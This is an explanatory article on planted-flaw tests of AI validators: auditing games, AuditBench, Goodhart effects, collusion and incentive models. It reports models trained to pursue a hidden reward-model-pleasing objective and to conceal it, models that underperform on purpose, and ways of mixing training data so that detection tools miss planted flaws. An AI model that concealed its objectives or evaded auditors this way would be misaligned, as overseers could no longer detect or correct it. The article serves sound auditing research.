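# Gaming and collusion in planted-flaw tests of AI validators

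## How planted flaws are used to test a validator

A planted-flaw test measures how well an inspector finds defects. Someone deliberately builds a defect into a system, records it, and gives the system to the inspector without saying what is wrong. The share of planted defects the inspector finds over many trials (the detection rate) estimates the inspector's skill. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by hiding mock weapons in luggage.

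In AI, the inspector is a validator, which examines an AI system and reports on its safety. A validator can be an audit firm, a single expert or an automated agent. The planted flaw is often a bad habit, such as inventing citations, that researchers train into a language model. They call such a model a "model organism", after the animals that biologists breed to carry a known disease.

Demand for validators has grown faster than agreement on how to grade them. In December 2026 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of that month, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors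 to ‘monitor model safety’*.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires large developers of the most powerful models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. California and New York have similar AI safety laws but require no such audit, according to the law firm DWT in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience working with people who have technical expertise in the safety of such models, but the Act does not require the auditor to show that it can find a flaw. The audit checks whether the developer complies with its duties under the Act, so a firm could do the job for years without anyone learning whether it would notice a dangerous model.

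### Why a clean report is hard to check

Most inspectors build up a track record. A weather forecaster turns out right or wrong by the next evening, and a building inspector's mistakes show up as leaks. AI validators can't build a record this way, because the harms they guard against are rare or must never happen at all. The Illinois Act defines catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in a hundred has a flaw that would lead to such an event. A firm that approved every model without examining it would still have about an 82% chance of making no mistakes in twenty audits. A superb firm would do a little better, but clients couldn't tell the two apart by their records unless catastrophes occurred.

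The real flaws a validator finds are some evidence of its skill, but they don't show what share of the flaws it caught. A firm that has reported three real flaws may have found three out of three or three out of thirty, because nobody knows how many it missed. When testers plant the flaws themselves, they know the total and can count the misses. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) gives much the same reason for building a flawed model, which is that only a known objective provides clear criteria for judging whether the auditors got it right.

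### The steps of a test

A test has four roles. The commissioner, who might be a regulator, a developer or a buyer of audits, orders the test, sets its rules and uses the result. The designer chooses and builds the flaw. The validator looks for it, and the referee enforces the rules and judges the validator's report. Researchers often call the designer the red team and the validator the blue team, terms borrowed from security exercises.

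*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues) describes an auditing game that shows the whole sequence. Anthropic ran the game in 2025, with its own staff as commissioner, designer and referee. Four blue teams played auditors at an invented company. Under the rules, they had about a day to look for anything concerning, then about two days to explain one odd habit that the company would point out. They could not use outside data, because a team might then have compared the doctored training data with Anthropic's real data, a shortcut unavailable in a real audit. The UK AI Security Institute later ran a game of the same form, with models that underperform on purpose.

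An information barrier kept the blue teams from learning anything about the flaw or how the red team planted it. Chatbots learn partly from a reward model, a second AI system that imitates how human judges would score their answers. The red team invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high marks to any recipe with chocolate in it. It generated fake documents about these errors, many of them citing a fictional Oxford study, and trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on them. Then it trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52. The hidden objective was to do whatever reward models score highly, even where users would not like it. The model at first disclosed this objective in about 40% of its responses to prompts designed to extract it. After the red team trained it to conceal the objective, the rate fell to 3%.

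Next the designer has to confirm that the flaw is there. Training does not always install what the designer intended, and a validator who misses a flaw that isn't there has made no mistake. For this check, Marks and colleagues had held back five of the 52 errors, so the red team never trained the model on examples of them. The finished model still exploited those five in 45% of the cases where it could, against 17% for the original Claude 3.5 Haiku, which suggests that it had learned a general objective rather than 47 separate habits.

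A validator's score depends partly on the flaw it is tested on. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested a detection method on seven models from *AuditBench* (2026), a ready-made suite of language models with hidden behaviours. They chose the seven by filtering the suite for how clearly each model showed its planted behaviour. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent looked for biases planted in clinical models. When the agent could only query a model, it was more successful the more often the model's written reasoning openly relied on the bias (a correlation of 0.79).

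With the flaw confirmed, the search can begin. Access varied between Anthropic's teams, and so did the results:

| Team | Access | Route to the hidden objective | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder | 1.5 |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | Sparse autoencoder and prefill attacks | 31 |
| 3 | Model weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Prefill attacks, then a keyword search of the data | 10 |
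| 4 | API only | Not found | More than 70 |

A sparse autoencoder splits a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. All three successful teams reached the answer by finding the fake documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the pretraining texts they received.

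Team 4 consisted of researchers from outside Anthropic. They could only send the model prompts through an API (a programming interface) and read its replies, which Marks and colleagues regarded as the access an external auditor would have. They never found the root cause, and they identified fewer than 15% of the related behaviours. Anthropic called access to the training data crucial in this game, but Team 4's result doesn't establish that outside auditors need it, because it was the only team in this condition, had different people and had a day less for the second part. In practice, Team 3 also used the model only by querying it. Its queries turned up the phrases "reward model" and "Oxford study", which it could then search for in a body of data that Team 4 didn't have.

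The last step is scoring. To succeed, a team had to trace the odd habit (ending poems with a verse about the poem itself) to the supposed errors of reward models, and list more than 90% of those 52 errors. Under the instructions, a team also lost a point for every behaviour it listed that had a different cause.

Without a deduction of that kind, an auditor could get a perfect score by reporting every imaginable problem. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audit 32 models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They had planted one flaw in each of 24 models and left 8 clean, and they fixed the judging rules before any run. GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, which would earn nearly full marks from a referee who counts only finds. But it also listed an average of 17 problems per run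 on the clean models. Of all the reports that a program could check, 60% failed, though most of those described something real but small.

### What the validator knows beforehand

Both of these tests were blind, but "blind" can mean several things. Before starting, a validator may or may not know that tests exist, when one is running, which flaw families are likely, and which flaw is present. A flaw family is a group of flaws that the same search method tends to find. A validator can know some of these things without knowing the others, and each kind of knowledge makes its score less reliable in a different way.

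Once test scores decide who gets hired, it is nearly impossible to hide that the tests exist. A firm that knows only this can already prepare by choosing staff and tools to suit the tests. How much it would prepare depends on how it divides its effort between planted flaws and all other flaws.

A validator that knows when it is being tested can try harder on that job than on the rest. Anthropic's teams knew from their instructions, which mentioned a "model organism" and said that the organisers believed they knew the correct answers. The three successes therefore show what auditors can do when they are sure there is something to find. In an ordinary audit, a team that has found nothing after a day can reasonably stop. Liu and Yang concealed the test. Their prompt read like a routine request, did not mention planted flaws, and did not distinguish clean models from flawed ones.

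Liu and Yang's prompt did, however, name the three kinds of flaw they had planted: a group of patients whose risk the model underestimates, a risk factor that works in the wrong direction, and an abrupt jump in risk at an arbitrary value. For comparison, they used their knowledge of the three kinds to write an ordinary audit script, and gave it a list of established risk factors. The script found all 24 flaws. So a program with no general auditing ability can outscore a leading AI model if its writer knows which kinds of flaw to look for. Liu and Yang acknowledge that their study doesn't show what GPT-6 Astra would find if the prompt didn't name them.

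Anthropic's teams received no list of families, but the wording of the rules still helped them. The researcher who solved the game for team 1 took the phrase "potentially concerning" behaviours from the instructions, gave the model a sentence built around it, and looked at which internal features became active. One of those features concerned errors in reward models.

A validator that already knows which flaw is present isn't really being tested, and this knowledge can leak by accident. Liu and Yang noticed before their first run that their tool's error messages exposed the layer of code that added the flaw, and they fixed the problem. In Anthropic's game, the language model that wrote the fake documents kept reusing invented names, and team 3 found one of the documents by searching for a "Carlos Mendoza". Marks and colleagues believe the team would have succeeded anyway, since it was about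 to search for "reward model". However, a flaw that arose on its own would not come with reused names to search for.

Games with human auditors can't be repeated with people who have learned the answer, which *AuditBench* lists among their drawbacks. The game was meant to have a single team with sparse autoencoders, but one auditor in New York found the documents in 90 minutes, before most of the team in California was awake. The organisers had to separate that auditor and anyone else who had seen the solution from the rest of the team.

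### Goodhart's law and collusion

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less useful once people have a reason to raise it. A planted-flaw test measures the detection rate on planted flaws, but the commissioner cares about the detection rate on flaws that arose naturally. Goodhart pressure is the incentive to raise the first rate in ways that leave the second unchanged or lower it.

Anthropic illustrated the gaming of a test with King Lear, who divides his kingdom according to how much his daughters say they love him and gets false flattery from two of them. But a test can be gamed without anyone lying. A conscientious audit firm might read every published account of past tests, buy the tools that found the planted flaws, drop the ones that found nothing, and hire people who did well. Each step looks like professional development, and the firm's reports remain truthful. Its score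 rises, but it may get worse at finding other flaws because it spends less time looking for them.

If commissioners keep hiring whichever validators score best, those whose habits happen to suit the tests will win the work and the others will leave the market, even if no firm changes its methods.

None of this does much harm if planted flaws closely resemble real ones, because a validator that practices finding them is also practicing its job. The harm grows as planted flaws become less like real ones. That difference is hard to measure because nobody has a full list of the real flaws, which is also why testers need to plant them.

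Collusion is an agreement in which someone on the designing side helps the validator score well. In the simplest case, a designer sells or leaks the answer. The agreement can also be tacit, just as two neighboring petrol stations can keep prices high without discussing them. A designer who wants to be hired again has little reason to embarrass a well-known audit firm, and can stick to flaw families the firm is known to handle well. A friendly referee can read a vague report generously. The firm notices that the tests are easy for it and doesn't complain, and the developer paying for the audits is pleased to have a highly rated auditor. Because nobody has discussed an arrangement, everyone involved could deny one under oath, and an investigator would find no messages to contradict them.

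The safeguards in the Illinois Act cover the relationship between the developer and the auditor. Neither may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on what the audit finds. The Act sets no comparable rule for dealings between an auditor and the people who design tests of its skill, because it doesn't require such tests.

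## How scoring on planted flaws shifts a validator's effort

An audit firm that spends more time on the kinds of flaw that tests contain has less time for everything else. Economists worked out the basic theory of this trade-off in 1991, using schoolteachers and building contractors as examples.

### Rewarding one task out of several

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, tried to explain why so many people earn a fixed wage even when their employer could measure and reward their output. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' exam results. Exams measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so critics expected teachers to neglect those two qualities.

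In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides attention among several tasks and finds the work more tiring as the total grows. Pay is a fixed sum plus a bonus for measured performance. The worker spends each hour where it earns the most, so even a small bonus on the measured task draws all attention away from the unmeasured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people don't mind working up to a point, so with no bonus the worker still puts in some hours and divides them as the employer asks. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract is therefore a fixed wage. They prove this for a home contractor whose courtesy and attention to detail matter but can't be measured.

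Tasks don't always compete so directly. In a more general version of the model, the best bonus for the measured task is B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂), scaled down for risk and measurement error. B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much harder each task becomes as the worker does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes harder as the worker does more of it. If the tasks compete for time, C₁₂ is positive and the employer should cut the bonus, perhaps below zero. If work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should rise. Much of the disagreement about planted-flaw tests is about C₁₂, or whether looking for planted flaws makes a validator's unmeasured work harder or easier, and by how much.

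Tests measure how well an audit firm finds the flaw families they contain, but not how well it finds all the others. Illinois forbids an auditor's pay to depend on what the audit finds, a rule similar to the fixed wage that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend. But if test scores decide which firm gets next year's contract, the contract acts as a bonus for finding the flaw families in the tests.

Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, studied American nursing homes after a new policy made some of their quality scores public. As predicted, quality improved on the published measures and got worse on the unpublished ones. Lu found no evidence that the homes had cut what they put into quality overall, so they seem to have moved effort from the unpublished measures to the published ones.

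The theory also applies to automated auditors. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt it to AI agents and prove that an agent optimised against an incomplete evaluation will neglect whatever the evaluation leaves out. An agent can also neglect qualities that the evaluation measures but gives too little weight. Wang and Huang express this with a distortion index, λ(r/w) + (1 − λ), where r is the weight a quality has in the evaluation, w is the weight it deserves, and λ is the degree to which the agent works for the score rather than the real goal. An index above 1 predicts too much effort on that quality, and an index below 1 predicts too little.

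### A worked example with two flaw families

Suppose real flaws come in two families. Family A is easy to plant, like an odd habit that a designer can train into a model. Family B is hard to plant, like a fault that appears only after weeks of use. 30% of real flaws belong to A and 70% to B. Designers mostly plant the easy kind, so 90% of the planted flaws belong to A and 10% to B. A firm has 4 units of effort for each audit, and effort spent looking for one family doesn't help it find the other. All these numbers are invented.

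The example also needs a rule that links effort to detection. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) lists the exponential form among those used most often in search theory. Under this rule, the share of flaws found is 1 − e^(−y), where y is the effort spent in one place. One unit of effort finds 63% of the flaws in a family, and each further unit finds 63% of those still missed, so two units find 86% and three find 95%.

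A firm that divides its effort equally spends 2 units on each family and finds 1 − e^(−2), or 0.865, of the flaws in each. It gets this score whatever the test contains, and it detects real flaws at the same rate.

The firm can raise its score by moving effort to A. Further effort raises the score at a rate of 0.9e^(−a) after a units on A and 0.1e^(−b) after b units on B. At an equal split, extra effort on A raises the score nine times as fast as extra effort on B, so the firm keeps moving effort to A until the two rates are equal, when a − b = ln 9, or about 2.20. Since a + b = 4, the firm puts 3.10 units into A and 0.90 into B. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) gives the general formula for dividing a search between two places. With total effort E and a probability p that the target is in the first place, the searcher should put ½[E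 + ln(p/(1 − p))] there, provided E is large enough to make searching both places worthwhile.

With this split, the firm finds 1 − e^(−3.10) = 0.955 of A and 1 − e^(−0.90) = 0.594 of B. Its score rises by 5 percentage points to 0.9 × 0.955 + 0.1 × 0.594 = 0.919, while its detection rate on real flaws falls by 16 percentage points to 0.3 × 0.955 + 0.7 × 0.594 = 0.702.

A firm that cared only about real flaws would use the same formula with p = 0.3. It would spend 1.58 units on A and 2.42 on B, finding 0.793 of A and 0.911 of B. That comes to 0.876 of real flaws, the most that 4 units can achieve. The same firm would get the lowest test score of the three:

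| How the firm divides its effort | Effort on A | Effort on B | Test score | Real flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.865 | 0.865 |
| To maximise its score | 3.10 | 0.90 | 0.919 | 0.702 |
| To find the most real flaws | 1.58 | 2.42 | 0.805 | 0.876 |

For a firm that works only for its score, Wang and Huang's index is 3 for family A (0.9/0.3) and 0.14 for family B (0.1/0.7), so the firm neglects B even though the test includes it.

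Hong studies a searcher who is honestly mistaken about where the target is likely to be, and who can therefore do worse than someone following another plan. An audit firm could make the same mistake by assuming that real-world flaws come in the same mix as the flaws in past tests. It would then choose 3.10 and 0.90 in good faith, and a commissioner watching it work couldn't distinguish it from a firm gaming the score.

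### When specialisation does little harm

If the test has the same mix of flaws as the world, the split of effort that maximises the score also finds the most real flaws. The match doesn't have to be exact. A firm that maximised its score on a test made up half of A would find 0.865 of real flaws, a percentage point below the best possible. At 70% A, it would find 0.829. Most of the loss in the example comes from raising A's share of the test from 70% to 90%.

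A commissioner with a rough idea of how common each family is could therefore do fairly well. But the real mix is hard to estimate, and it may drift as AI systems become more complicated. Wang and Huang point out that an AI agent with ten tools has 45 pairs of tools, and that a pair can go wrong in ways that neither tool would alone. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share of possible problems it covers shrinks towards zero. A designer who planted flaws one tool at a time would fall behind for the same reason.

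Specialisation also matters less when methods carry over between families. Suppose half the effort spent on one family also counts towards the other. A firm that wants the highest score now puts all 4 units into A, which gives it the equivalent of 2 units on B as well. It finds 0.982 of A, 0.865 of B and 0.900 of real flaws. The best possible result for real flaws is 0.954, so the loss has shrunk from 17 points to 5, even though the firm looks more specialised than before. A narrow choice of tools is therefore poor evidence of harm without knowing what else those tools can find.

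Some methods carry over to other kinds of flaw much better than others. An auditor who reads through a model's training data might notice many kinds, but Liu and Yang's audit script was written for three kinds and would be little help with a fourth.

A lopsided test does the most damage in quick, low-budget audits, because a large enough budget makes up for a bad split of effort. Hong proves that even a searcher with the wrong probabilities becomes almost certain to find the target if the search goes on long enough. With 8 units of effort, the score-maximising firm in the original example would find 96% of real flaws, against a best possible 98%. With 2 units, it would ignore family B and find 26%, when it could have found 66%.

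### How buyers can reward specialists by accident

Specialisation can spread through a market even if no firm changes how it divides its effort. Suppose three firms, each with a third of the work, divide their effort in the three ways shown in the table. On average they score 0.863 and find 81.4% of real flaws. If buyers then give all the work to the top scorer, the average score rises to 0.919, but the share of real flaws found drops to 70.2%.

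Buyers could make this mistake even when a much better firm is available. A firm that divided 5 units of effort equally would score 0.918 and find 0.918 of real flaws, but it would lose the contract by a tenth of a percentage point to a firm that finds 0.702 of them.

Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, modelled a similar process among research laboratories. A hundred labs test new hypotheses, of which one in ten is true, and can publish only the positive results. Careful work produces fewer false positives but takes longer. At each step an old lab closes, and a new one copies the methods of a lab with a strong publication record, with small random changes. No lab cheats or responds to incentives, yet the labs became less careful over the generations and false findings multiplied. Letting labs repeat published experiments slowed the decline but didn't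 stop it, even though a failed replication took a hundred times as much from the original lab's record as a new publication added.

Auditing could work in much the same way, since people who leave a successful firm to start their own take its methods with them. The analogy is imperfect because labs in the model gain by being less careful, whereas the specialised audit firm works as hard as its rivals but looks in the wrong places.

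How quickly this happens depends on how closely buyers follow the scores. In Lu's study, demand for nursing homes became sensitive to the published measures, so at least some buyers follow them. Investors can add to the effect. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market in which AI developers compete on benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and both customers and funders respond to the results. The benchmarks gave more weight to reasoning and coding than customers did, and the developers' abilities shifted toward those skills. High scorers also attracted more capital, which paid for more development. However, Dave and colleagues built the mismatch between benchmarks and customer priorities into the simulation, and they present its results as hypotheses to test in real markets.

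### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines Goodhart's law in terms of people who optimise for a metric. That definition covers a firm that shifts its effort to suit a test, but not the market route, where no firm is optimising for anything. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) offers a broader scheme of four variants, all of which can occur in planted-flaw tests: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

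The regressional variant arises because a measured score is partly skill and partly luck, so picking the highest score also selects for luck. If twenty firms each find 80% of flaws and each takes a test with ten planted flaws, there is about a 90% chance that at least one will find all ten. A buyer who hires that firm still gets one that finds 80% of flaws. Retakes make this worse. In the simulation by Dave and colleagues, each developer's published score is its best result so far, so luck can only push it up. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says this variant seems the easiest to beat, since a statistician who knows how noisy a test is can mark down the highest scores. A longer test also reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct for specialisation. The firm that spends 3.10 units on A would average 0.919 on a test of any length.

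In the extremal variant, a score tracks quality over the ordinary range but not at the top. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. A commissioner could be misled in this way by checking the test only on firms that divide their effort equally. With 3, 4 and 5 units of effort, these firms score 0.777, 0.865 and 0.918, and each score equals the share of real flaws found. The commissioner would think the test perfect, but the specialist's score of 0.919 lies just outside the range checked.

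Choosing the top scorer can therefore be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these outcomes weak and strong Goodhart, and prove that which one occurs depends on how common very large gaps between measure and goal are. The twenty equally good firms are a weak case, because the buyer neither gains nor loses by choosing the top scorer. A market with even a few extreme specialists can produce a strong case.

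Causal Goodhart begins when the commissioner intervenes. Manheim and Garrabrant describe pupils whose results on two tests are correlated. If a teacher then trains them in test-taking, their results on one test predict less about their results on the other. A commissioner might similarly notice that firms that study past planted flaws also find more real ones, and require every firm to study them. If those firms studied because they were diligent, the rule would raise everyone's score without making the other firms diligent.

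The adversarial variant requires someone with goals of their own, so it covers both the score-maximising firm in the worked example and collusion. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a possibly untrue story from colonial India, in which the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) analyses a contemporary case on Kaggle, a website that runs machine-learning competitions. Contestants put too much effort into mechanical work, which AI has made easier and which inflates their results, and too little into the creative work that the organisers value.

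### Whether a narrow incentive is better than none

The specialised firm should be compared with the same firm when it faces no test, and an untested firm may not try very hard. If the untested firm divided its effort perfectly, it would need only about 2.25 units to find 0.702 of real flaws, the same share the score-maximising firm finds with 4. So if the test raises a firm's effort to 4 units from anything below 2.25, the firm finds more real flaws despite specialising. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, counts extra effort and the discovery of talent among the benefits of competition, even when an imperfect measure decides who wins. In economic models of the kind Braganza draws on, the best reward is weaker when the measure is poorer, and falls to zero only when the measure is useless.

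Most auditors presumably also want to find real flaws. A firm that gave equal weight to its score and to real detection would spend 2.20 units on A and 1.80 on B. It would score 0.884 and find 0.851 of real flaws, so halving the weight on the score removes most of the damage. If buyers choose on scores alone, though, this firm loses to the specialist. Braganza simulated personal motives and competition together and found that the motives can hold back a drift towards working purely for the measure, but competition can still leave people less able to pursue their shared goal. Braganza calls this lock-in.

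Selection doesn't have to favour poor methods. *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020), a reply to the work on bad science, shows that high effort can evolve again, even without replication, once labs can use theory to choose more promising hypotheses. The equivalent for auditors would be knowing which flaws are likely in a given system, which would help a firm win work only if the test contained those flaws.

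A gamed score may also put firms in the right order. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* reports that nursing homes respond strongly to a central inspection and that nearly all of the improvement disappears as soon as the inspection ends. The ratings still predict which homes are better. In the two-family example, if every firm maximised its score, the firm with the most effort available would rank first on both planted and real flaws, although every score would be too high. The order becomes unreliable when some firms specialise more than others.

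Practice on planted flaws may or may not build general skill, and the evidence from pay-for-performance schemes in medicine is mixed. *How Financial and Reputational Incentives Can Be Used to Improve Medical Care* describes effects in both directions. In one British scheme, some of the improvement in rewarded areas seems to have come at the expense of unrewarded conditions. In another, an early reduction in hospital deaths was later no longer measurable, possibly because better care had spread to conditions outside the scheme.

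Commissioners could also divide the work between firms. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when tasks are separable, an employer does best to give the easily measured ones to one worker and the hard-to-measure ones to another, with stronger rewards for the first worker. A commissioner could hire one firm, chosen by its test score, to look for family A and pay another a fixed fee to look for family B. That requires knowing what family B is, so it won't work for flaws that nobody has thought of.

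The case against narrow tests is strongest if audit firms would work nearly as hard without them, if skill at finding planted flaws carries over poorly, and if buyers act on small differences in score. A large increase in effort alone would be enough to make the tests worthwhile. In the example, the firm must spend about 1.75 more units than it would untested, or fewer if its methods carry over. A commissioner could measure the carry-over directly by letting validators practise on one flaw family and then testing them on another. The extra effort is harder to observe because it depends on how hard the same firms would have worked untested.

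## Evidence that flaw finders specialise in planted flaws

Several research groups have let software tools and AI agents practise auditing on some flaws and then tested them on others. But nobody appears to have published data on whether an AI audit firm changed its methods, tools or hiring after clients began scoring it on planted flaws. The existing evidence can show how much a firm would gain by specialising and what it would then miss, but we can only infer whether firms respond that way.

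### The same flaws planted in four ways

*AuditBench* provides the most detailed comparison. It has 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, the researchers trained two models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and the other two on 40,000 documents describing fictional evaluations in which a model had behaved that way.

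At first, many of these models would describe their flaw if asked. The announcement of *AuditBench* gives disclosure rates of about 9% for models trained on demonstrations and 51% for models trained on documents. The researchers therefore trained every model to conceal its flaw. One model in each pair learned from examples of answers that did not reveal the flaw. The other had stronger training that also penalised answers revealing it, which cut disclosure to about 1% or 2%.

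An AI agent then audited every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit and succeeded if any was right, so wrong guesses were not penalised. With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the flaw in 35.5% of audits. The best tool, scaffolded text completion, raised this to 58.0%. In scaffolded text completion, a second AI system writes the openings of many different texts, and the model under audit continues them as plain text instead of replying as a chatbot.

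That average combines very different results for the two ways of planting flaws. On models trained on documents, text completion found 86.6% of flaws after the weaker concealment training and 82.6% after the stronger. Each of the four versions makes up a quarter of the suite, so text completion must have averaged about 31% on models trained on demonstrations. When those models also received the stronger concealment training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse than chat.

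This is probably because a model trained on documents about its own flaw tends to write similar documents when it continues plain text, whereas a model trained on demonstrations was not trained on any such documents.

*AuditBench* warns that a benchmark built around a single way of training can create false confidence in tools that fail on harder models. An audit firm that practised only on models trained on documents would learn to rely on text completion and could truthfully advertise a detection rate of about 85%. But it would miss the same flaw about two-thirds of the time in a model that had picked it up from demonstrations. If the firm had practised only on models with the weaker concealment training, it might also invest in interpretability tools, which read or alter a model's internal activity. On average, these tools raised the agent's success on such models from 40.2% to 46.9%,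 but lowered it by 3.5 points on models with the stronger concealment training.

The researchers had to guard against the same mistake, because their tools needed a lot of adjustment before the agent could use them. They reserved 12 models for tuning the tools and left out the other 44. The 12 covered six of the behaviours, each planted in both ways, all with the weaker concealment training. However, the published averages seem to include these 12 models. The results for two of the six behaviours cover 64 audits each, or 16 for each of the four versions, including the two used for tuning.

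The choice of those 12 models also makes one of the main results harder to interpret. None of them had the stronger concealment training, so the tools may do badly on models that did partly because nobody adjusted the tools for such models. The simpler explanation is that better concealment makes a flaw harder to find, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Some planted flaws may also be too faint to find. Kane and colleagues screened 13 *AuditBench* models and kept seven. The other six didn't show the planted behaviour clearly enough, even in response to prompts meant to trigger it.

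### Detecting the planting instead of the flaw

A tool can find a planted flaw by detecting that the model was recently trained on a narrow subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on 33 model organisms. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give bad advice, six had learned to hide a secret word, and one had learned to prefer cats.

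Their method compares the model before and after training planted the flaw. They ran 10,000 passages of random web text through both versions, recorded the internal activity at the first five words or word fragments of each passage, and averaged the difference. Then they translated this average into words. Between 20% and 80% of the top words related to the subject of the training, although the web text did not. When they added the difference back into the model's activity as it wrote, the model produced text much like its training data.

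An AI agent with access to these traces and five exchanges with the model identified the broad aim of the training in 91% of cases. Without the traces, an agent did so in 39%, even with 50 exchanges. With the traces but no exchanges, an agent did so in 82%.

Identifying the broad aim is an undemanding standard. For a model with false beliefs about baking, it was enough to recognise that the training concerned baking, which would tell a developer little in a real audit. The agent with traces and five exchanges gave a detailed and largely correct account for only 30% of the models.

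Minder and colleagues found few or no such traces after ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. This method would therefore probably miss a flaw that arose during ordinary training, however well it scored on planted flaws. The traces could still help detect sabotage, because someone who secretly planted a flaw by narrow training would leave the same traces as a test designer.

Designers can remove most of the traces by mixing unrelated text into the training data. Adding one part web text to ten parts flaw-related text weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts, the agents could no longer reliably identify even the broad aim. But mixing can also weaken the flaw. One of the three models tested, Llama 3.2 1B, lost its traces quickly but learned the false facts less well.

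*How to train your model organism* advises against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason to. In all six comparisons on its clinical models, mixing made the model's written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's. With one chat dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning was bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original. The clinical models' internal activity already had almost no readable traces, so there was little for mixing to remove.

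The paper's preferred remedy is to blend the finished model's weights back towards the original, stopping before the flaw fades. The results come from realism checks, and the paper acknowledges that Goodhart's law could apply to these checks too if designers optimised for them.

Careless planting can also make a flaw harder to find than it should be. *How to train your model organism* retrained 80 published models that hide a rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The published versions had lost some of their general ability, and the more of it retraining restored, the more the logit lens, an interpretability tool, improved at recovering the rule. In the clinical models, a race bias was more visible when the model had kept more of its medical knowledge, but a gender bias was less visible when the model had kept more of its chat ability.

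In all these comparisons, a flaw may be easy to find simply because the model shows it more often. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They planted three harmless habits in small models: false beliefs about cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a tendency to bring up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods for each habit, adjusting the training until the resulting models showed the habit about equally often.

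The success of four interpretability tools varied widely across seven training methods. One method, which altered part of the model's original training data to imitate a flaw that arises during normal development, often produced the models that were hardest to interpret. Habits were even harder to detect in a second model that had learned them by imitating the first. Tests that use standard planting methods may therefore overstate how well these tools would detect real flaws.

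Apart from these patterns, Szablewski and colleagues found no consistent order of difficulty. A training method that made one habit easy to read could make another hard to read, and the order also changed with the tool and the underlying model. Knowing how a designer usually plants flaws would therefore be of limited use to a firm, because it would also need to know which of its tools suited that method on that kind of model.

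Methods that work on one test model can fail on a close copy of it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Anthropic's auditing game, using the same fake documents about the errors of reward models. The original model revealed information about those errors in 1.2% of samples when asked to write the user's next message, and in 11.4% when asked to complete a passage about "the assistant". On the rebuilt model, both rates were close to zero.

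Sheshadri and colleagues started from a different language model and changed parts of the training, so the cause is unclear. But an audit firm that had adopted the two techniques because they succeeded in the original game would have learned almost nothing from them here.

### Automated auditors that practise on planted flaws

An automated auditor can be trained on hundreds of planted flaws, so researchers can measure how well its skill carries over to new ones. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) made several hundred copies of a language model and planted a different behaviour in each. They trained a single add-on, called an introspection adapter, on all the copies together. Attaching the adapter to a copy makes that copy describe its planted behaviour. The hope is that the adapter will also work on flaws it wasn't trained on.

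It did so for flaws similar to those in its training. The planted behaviours fell into categories, such as harmful roleplay and backdoors, which appear only after a trigger. In one set of experiments, Shenoy and colleagues varied the number of categories used to train the adapters, then tested them on new behaviours from the same collection. Adapters trained on one category correctly described 20.5% of the new behaviours, compared with 64.4% for an adapter trained on seven.

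On the models from *AuditBench*, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, and then stopped rising. More varied training made the adapter much better at finding the kinds of flaw its own designers planted, but only slightly better at finding those planted by others.

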